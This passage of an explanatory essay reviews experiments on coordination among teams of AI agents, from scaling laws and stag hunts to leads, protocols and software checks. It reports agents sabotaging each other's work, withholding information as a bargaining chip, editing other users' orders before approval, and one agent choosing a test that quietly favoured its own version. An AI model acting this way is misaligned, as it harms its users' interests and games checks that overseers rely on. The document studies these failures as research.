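| 99% | 4.8 | 44.7 | 91.0 |
| 99.9% | 5.0 | 74.1 | 500 |

Under Amdahl's law, extra agents eventually stop helping but never make things worse. For an actual decline, the agents must also cost each other time. Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest testing a later rule that includes this cost, Gunther's Universal Scalability Law:

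speed-up = *n* / (1 + *αn*′ + *βnn*′), where *n*′ = *n* − 1

*α* measures the time spent waiting for shared resources, and *β* the time each pair of workers needs to stay consistent with each other. If *α* is 0.01 and *β* is 0.0001, ten workers are 9.1 times as fast as one, and a hundred are 34 times as fast. A thousand are only 9.0 times as fast, slightly slower than ten. A team's speed can therefore fall steeply as it grows, even when every member fully trusts the others and does its best.

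Mieczkowski and colleagues tested the comparison with computers by giving teams of one to five agents sets of 20 small programming tasks. In some sets nearly all the tasks were independent, and in others most depended on earlier ones. When the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, teams gained more from extra members on the mostly independent sets, as Amdahl's law predicts. The median speed-up over all the runs was 1.36.

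When the agents chose their own tasks, the median speedup was 0.88, so a typical run took longer than one agent working alone. The agents overwrote each other's files and started tasks before the work they depended on was ready. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Larger teams also sent more messages and used more tokens without getting faster.

Letting agents choose their own tasks did have one advantage, because faster agents could take over from slower ones. With fixed assignments, the slowest agent finished a round a median of 2.64 seconds after the average one, compared with 1.42 seconds when agents chose for themselves.

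The gap between 1.36 and 0.88 probably overstates what a lead agent would add, because the researchers' assignments were sensible and took none of the team's time, while a lead needs time to divide the work and can divide it badly.

### A thousand agents and one theorem

Martin's thousand-agent run produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, which is the best evidence that a very large team can work.

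Anthropic had produced the first such proof two months earlier, when dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines in 11 days. The agents stopped losing track of the project after they moved to Prove2Me, a platform that kept a graph of which statements depended on which. An agent could search the graph for an unproved statement that was ready to work on. The platform stored each statement in a separate file from its proof, so many agents could work without editing the same text.

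The thousand agents relied on their shared database instead of Prove2Me. They were about nine times as fast as the first team, used a third as many tokens and wrote a proof one seventh as long. But the comparison doesn't show the effect of team size, because the thousand agents also ran on a newer model and started with 47 results from the first proof.

Several features of the task made such a large team practical.

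**The work was already divided into parts.** The agents received a list of 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, and a one-sentence outline of the proof. Mathematicians had worked out the overall argument decades earlier, so the team didn't have to agree on what to build, unlike the swarms that had to design a fantasy game.

**A computer checked the results.** The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which software verifies every step. A grader checked each proof submitted to the shared store, so other agents could build on it without having to trust the agent that wrote it. Khatua and colleagues' pairs of agents had no such check, because neither agent could see its partner's copy of the code.

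**A failed attempt did little harm.** Every statement needed a proof, but one success was enough, however many agents had failed. This is almost the reverse of the minimum-effort game. Suppose that 16 agents try each of the 60 statements and each attempt has a 30% chance of success, independently of the others. At least one agent then succeeds on a given statement 99.7% of the time, and the team proves all 60 statements 82% of the time. With one agent per statement, the chance of proving them all would be practically zero. (Copies of a model often fail in the same way, so the real benefit of extra attempts is smaller.)

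The prompt told the lead to divide the problem and the helpers to expect tasks from the lead, so it was clear who assigned the work. Having a lead also reduces messages. In a group of 1,000 agents, a lead needs 999 lines of communication, while peers who all communicate with each other need 499,500.

**Each agent had its own sandbox.** When Martin's team ran 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Someone who saw only the success rate might have concluded that 100 agents can't coordinate.

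The run wasn't compared with ten or a hundred agents doing the same task in separate sandboxes, so it isn't clear that the team needed a thousand. Martin also calls the run a toy experiment. But it shows that a very large team can complete a task with many dependencies when the agents can find out what needs doing and check what others have done.

Teams of agents can also succeed at writing software. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns source code into a form computers can run. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000 in model use. Like a proof, a compiler can be tested objectively, and this one could build the Linux operating system.

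### Why the teams failed

A fully believable assurance that the others will do their part is enough when agents hold back only out of doubt. It would do much less for most of these teams:

| Team that struggled | Likeliest cause | Would the assurance help? |
|---|---|---|
| Game-building swarms with older models | conflicting edits | little, because the changes would still collide |
| Up to 16 agents sharing a budget | nobody taking responsibility for the cuts | no, and it might make agents less active |
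| Pairs of programmers | ignoring a partner's plans, or breaking promises | partly, if agents acted on it |
| Teams planning in Minecraft | splitting work that one agent should do | no |
| Small teams choosing their own tasks | conflicting edits and time spent on messages | little |
| Early attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem | lost information about the project | no |
| A hundred agents on one machine | hardware limits | no |

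The shared budget case most resembles the human experiments, because agents in larger groups did less. But doing nothing isn't safe in this case, since the budget runs out and most jobs fail. That seems closer to a volunteer's dilemma, a game in which everyone benefits if at least one player makes a small sacrifice, but each player would rather someone else did it.

If acting costs a tenth of what it brings each player, there is an equilibrium in which every player acts with probability

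1 − 0.1^(1/(*n* − 1))

The chance that a given player acts is 54% with four players and 14% with sixteen, and the chance that nobody acts rises from 5% to 9%. The fall in individual participation resembles the one Paliskara and colleagues found, though that doesn't show their agents reasoned this way. The agents may have thought that balancing the budget wasn't their job, which would fit the finding that adding a team lead raised scores at every team size. More confidence that others will act makes each player less likely to act in a volunteer's dilemma, but more likely to act in a stag hunt.

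Doubt may have played a part among the pairs of programmers. Khatua and colleagues hypothesize that models learn to distrust claims they can't verify, which is sensible with strangers but unhelpful when an agent can't see its partner's work. This doubt is about whether a partner's report is true, not whether the partner will take a risk. The agents also carried on with plans that no longer fitted together instead of retreating to a safe option.

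Anthropic told three agents to convert the same program, each into a different language, without telling them about each other. All three quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began sabotaging each other's work. The program could end up in only one language, so two of the three users would have been disappointed even if the agents had trusted each other.

Some groups fail because information doesn't reach the agent that needs it, or reaches it too late. In another of Paliskara and colleagues' experiments, agents arranged group orders and bookings in which one user had made a special request. In at least 94% of runs, someone had sent the request to the agent that completed the order, but only in 47% to 67% did that agent have it in view when it acted. Anthropic found a related problem in groups of four that had to pool their facts to choose the better of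 two options. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups running other models 17% to 36% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

Teams can also fail when an agent has all the necessary information. In a simulated clinic with 17 to 52 agents, each acting for a different caller, teams running Opus 5 failed to book some urgent patients by the deadline. In 80% of the missed cases where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, some agent ended up with all of them.

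These diagnoses mostly come from reading logs afterward, and several causes can operate at once. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* improves on this by automating one side of the agents' communication, which separates agents that couldn't cooperate from agents that could but didn't. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it.

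None of these studies isolates strategic uncertainty, or doubt about what others will do. To do that, researchers could have agents choose between a safe option and a risky one that depends on their teammates. They could script the teammates to always do their part, and tell only some of the agents that their teammates are reliable. If the informed agents took the risk and the others didn't, and the gap widened as the team grew, doubt about teammates would be the likely cause.

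## What has helped groups of AI agents coordinate

Researchers have tried several remedies used in human groups on AI agents, including messages, leaders, procedures and rewards. Of the experiments described here, only the stag hunts with messages have agents choose between a safe and a risky option. The others show what improves a struggling team, whatever the cause of its problems.

### One-word messages

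Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four agents play the stag hunt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*. The payoffs were 10, 3 and 0, for which the global-games rule favours hare in a group of four. In some groups, each agent first broadcast one non-binding word to the others.

With messages, cooperation rose from 0% to 96.7% in groups of four different models, and from 52.2% to 100% in groups made up of two pairs from the same model families. The word "stag" made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds, while vaguer words such as "together" worked less well. Brandts and Cooper's human managers likewise did best when they asked for a specific level of effort.

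Part of the gain may come from the prompt, because agents that could send a word were also told to use it to coordinate with the others. A fairer comparison would also encourage the agents that couldn't send anything to coordinate. The gain was also smaller in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, which used the same game and the same four models. With honest messages, all four agents hunted stag in 77% of rounds.

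Messages were less useful in a social dilemma. Madmoun and Lahlou had four agents contribute tokens to a pool, which grew by 60% before the agents shared it equally. The agents could then pay to punish each other. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but cut average earnings from 184 tokens to 128, apparently because other agents exploited and punished those that announced good intentions. When the pool quadrupled instead, an agent got back one token for each token it gave, so it lost nothing by giving. Messages then raised contributions from 55% to 100%, and earnings rose slightly.

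### False messages

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* also tested a scripted agent that always announced "stag" and then hunted hare. The stag hunt couldn't succeed with this agent in the group. The other three agents hunted stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43% in the second and 38% in the fifth. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hare for good, while Qwen and Llama usually kept trying for stag. The models that kept trying earned 0.45 points a round, compared with 2.42 for those that switched.

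In another version, the liar hunted hare only half the time. If the other three had always hunted stag, they would have averaged 5 points a round, more than the 3 they could get from hare. But all four hunted stag in only 12% of rounds, and the honest agents averaged 2.37 points. The liar's choices alone would have cut success from 77% to about 38%, so the rest of the drop to 12% seems to come from the others' loss of confidence.

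A group is much less fragile if it can lose a member and still succeed. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, a hunt needed only three of five agents. The agents chose in turn and could see earlier choices, so they were closer to showing their choices than promising them. For some agents, the simulator secretly reversed the choice, which changed both what the others saw and what counted towards the hunt.

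The hunt succeeded in 97% of rounds when one agent's choices were reversed, but in only 12% when four agents' choices were reversed. In the rounds with four reversals, the agents' original choices would have been enough for success 78% of the time, so most of the failures came directly from the reversals. The experiment had no matching five-agent groups without reversals, so it is hard to tell how much the false reports changed the agents' own choices.

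### Who hears whom

Honest messages can also fail if agents know that they can't hear everyone. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* compared groups that knew about limits on their communication with groups that didn't. All four agents hunted stag in this share of rounds:

| Who hears whom | Agents know about the arrangement | Agents don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone hears everyone | 70% | 100% |
| Each agent hears two neighbours | 5% | 100% |
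| A central agent hears everyone, and the rest hear only that agent | 0% | 80% |

The researchers conclude that agents began to doubt the others because they knew some messages were hidden, not because they had less information. This fits the theory of common knowledge, since an agent that doesn't know messages are hidden has no reason to wonder what the others have missed.

But the prompts differed in other ways. The prompt that explained the limits also included the question "Is it safe to cooperate?", and the other prompt left out the number of players. Even when every agent could hear all the others, success was 70% with one prompt and 100% with the other, so the wording alone may explain part of the difference.

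### Messages in working teams

Messages between agents greatly improved results in Paliskara and colleagues' shared-budget task, but in the clinic task, teams of four of the five models did at least as well without them. An urgent patient in the clinic counted as a success if an agent booked them in time and found a new appointment for anyone who lost a slot. Opus 5 teams succeeded with 81% of urgent patients without messages and about 70% with them.

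Agents could already find much of what they needed to know in the clinic's shared calendar and patient notes. Messaging also takes time, and an agent that writes to a colleague before booking may lose the slot. In the budget task, by contrast, agents had to decide whose jobs to cut, and they couldn't do that just by looking at a dashboard of running jobs.

### A lead for the shared budget

Paliskara and colleagues then added a lead with no jobs of its own to the budget teams. In some teams only the lead could change jobs, while in others it could only advise, though users told their agents to follow its decisions. Both kinds of lead improved results at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. An advisory lead can work because it gives everyone the same plan.

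When the researchers also told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value, teams with either kind of lead beat the single agent serving all users with four or eight users, but not with sixteen. The largest teams may have fallen short because the lead had to collect facts from sixteen agents, while the single agent received every request directly.

The comparison somewhat favours the leads, because their instructions were to spend the budget where it did the most good and not to aim for equal shares. The single agent's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone", which could encourage it to spread the budget too thinly.

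### An order of priority

A lead did much worse in a task where four users each wanted a software fix merged before a deadline. In the hardest version, the fixes needed 130 minutes on a shared test machine and only 105 were available. The best plan was to drop the least valuable fix, but each agent had a user who wanted theirs included. The teams achieved these shares of the best possible value:

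| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A single agent serving everyone | 79% | 79% |
| A team with no extra help | 65% | 55% |
| A lead without further guidance | 38% | 44% |
| An order of priority, no lead | 97% | 67% |
| An order, with the last fix dropped, no lead | 83% | 95% |
| A lead and an order | 45% | 67% |
| A lead and an order, with the last fix dropped | 95% | 96% |

This is a congestion problem, and the order of priority settles who goes and who waits, as Crawford's traffic light does. A lead without guidance adds another participant to the discussion but doesn't settle this.

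Each result with an order comes from only four or five runs, so the differences between those rows are uncertain. The single agent also wasn't told the order and might have done better with it. Still, Opus 5 teams did well with an order and no lead, which suggests that having the order decided mattered more than having a lead.

This may also explain why Anthropic's "CEO" prompt made little difference to its game-building swarms. In the budget task, a lead could compare jobs whose users had explained how important they were. A fantasy game comes with no such explanations, and the CEO ran on the same model as the other agents, so it presumably had the same poor taste in games. The title gave it authority but no guidance on what to build or how to keep the parts from clashing.

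### Instructions and software checks

In the clinic, giving every agent a set of instructions helped most. Agents had to find urgent patients a same-day appointment instead of offering an alternative, act on information that came from another caller, and book before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 teams and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5 teams. A single agent without these instructions reached 84.3% with Opus 5 and 74.2% with Sonnet 5.

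The clinic's large teams could therefore do well, but the instructions seem mainly to have corrected how each agent treated its own caller, so a single agent might have improved with them too. Opus 5's results under three different sets of instructions, all of which included the same-day rule, were within two points of each other.

Agents don't always follow the rules they are given. When personal assistants arranged group orders and bookings, house rules for food orders told them not to change another user's items until that user's agent had sent a message of approval. More than 90% of harmful edits to other users' items were still made before the other user's agent had sent any message. With house rules, Opus 5 teams honoured a user's special request 58% of the time, up from 44%, and Sonnet 5 teams did so 61% of the time, up from 37%. A single agent did so 88% of the time with Opus 5 and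 75% with Sonnet 5.

A software check worked better than giving one agent control. Paliskara and colleagues reran teams that had previously failed, with these results:

| Change for the rerun | Opus 5 runs that honoured the request | Sonnet 5 runs that honoured the request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 30% |
| Only a lead can place the order | 47% | 29% |
| Nobody can place the order with unread messages | 73% | 62% |
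| The same check, plus notes on each item and approval from each user's agent | 79% | 72% |

A lead can place an order too early as easily as any other agent. The check makes sure the request reaches the agent before it acts, which was often the missing step. These runs had all failed before, so their success rates aren't comparable with the single agent's.

### Protocols and small rewards

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, ten agents needed information from each other to finish tasks. Sharing cost nothing, and the researchers told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. They then tried three changes:

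- a protocol telling agents to request what they needed, send what others requested and submit finished tasks immediately
- a $1,000 bonus for each piece of information an agent sent, when a finished task earned $10,000
- hiding other agents' earnings, along with public notices and the agent's record of its own past thoughts

The reported changes imply these shares of the best possible result:

| Model | No change | Protocol | Bonus | Hidden earnings |
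|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 31% | 49% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 77% | 67% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 82% | 67% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 10% | 7% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 69% | 62% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 81% | 80% | 79% |

The researchers see the protocol as a remedy for agents that don't know how to proceed and the bonus as a remedy for agents that withhold information. This fits o3, which often described information as a bargaining chip and gained most from the bonus. It fits GPT-5-mini less well. That model's main problem was withholding, since it reached 95% when software answered its requests automatically, but the protocol helped it more than the bonus did. The protocol also addressed withholding, because it included an instruction to send other agents what they asked for.

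The bonus was larger than it first looks, because each task needed four pieces of information and other agents could earn $4,000 by sending them all. It also rewarded agents for sending information, whatever anyone else did. Brandts and Cooper's bonus paid people only when the whole group made an effort, so they still had to trust each other. The experiment with agents therefore doesn't show how a bonus would work in a stag hunt. All of its models are from 2025 or earlier.

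### Advice from earlier games

People in a minimum-effort game did better when earlier players gave them good advice, but Madmoun and Lahlou found that advice can also hurt. Their AI agents played several games in a row, and after each one Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a short lesson for the next. The early games included short prisoner's dilemmas, and the lessons recommended defecting from the start.

In the final game, a ten-round social dilemma with punishment, these agents earned 27% less than agents that had played no earlier games. When the researchers replaced the lessons with empty advice such as "Consider your options carefully", agents that had played the same early games earned 19% more than those that had played none. The loss therefore came from the lessons rather than from playing the earlier games. Developers who pass one team's lessons to another should check that both teams face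 the same kind of problem.

### Growth, partners and binding commitments

None of these experiments tests gradual growth, free choice of partners or promises that gradually become binding, all of which have helped groups of people coordinate.

Growing a group gradually could be easier with agents than with people. Weber's human newcomers could only watch the group's record, but a developer can copy an existing agent along with its full context. If an addition causes trouble, the developer can restore the team to its last successful size. An experiment could grow teams from two agents to a hundred by adding copied members, newcomers who read the record, or newcomers who know nothing, and compare all three with teams that start at full size.

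Letting agents choose their partners might have helped the groups with a liar. The three honest agents usually noticed the lie within a round and so knew which member to exclude, but they had no way to remove the liar or hunt without it.

Binding commitments may suit software best. Suppose the hundred companies deciding whether to adopt a shared protocol hand the decision to a program they can all inspect. The program switches them all if every company signs up by noon, and otherwise keeps them all on the old format. A company that signs gets 10 if they switch and 3 if they don't, but never 0, so it no longer has to trust the other ninety-nine to switch.

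One missing signature still blocks the change, so if each of the hundred companies signed independently with a probability of 0.9, the change would almost never happen. But the average payoff would be just over 3, compared with 0.30 when companies switch without a guarantee, because the program removes the loss from a failed attempt. That should persuade more companies to sign.

*CoopEval* (2026) includes a similar tool, a mediator whose full plan the players know in advance. Each agent proposes a mediator, and the group picks one by approval voting, where each player can support several proposals. The games are social dilemmas, so the mediator has to overcome the players' temptation to defect. In a stag hunt, it would only have to remove their doubt about whether the others will cooperate, which should be easier.

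### When agents have different owners

A single developer can run such a program and make every agent use it. Companies that don't trust each other first have to agree on who runs it, and then check that the running program is the one they inspected. An agent's promise is even harder to check, because outsiders usually can't see its instructions, and its owner can change them afterward. Excluding a dishonest agent may not work for long if its owner can return with a new one under another name.

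Agents may also lack the authority to make a commitment. In Anthropic's experiment with three agents converting one program into different languages, some agents running Claude Mythos 5 settled the conflict with a tournament to see which version performed best. The agent using Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour its own version. It won, and the other two handed over the program, abandoning what their users had asked for. The agreement did not bind the users, who could have told their agents to start again.
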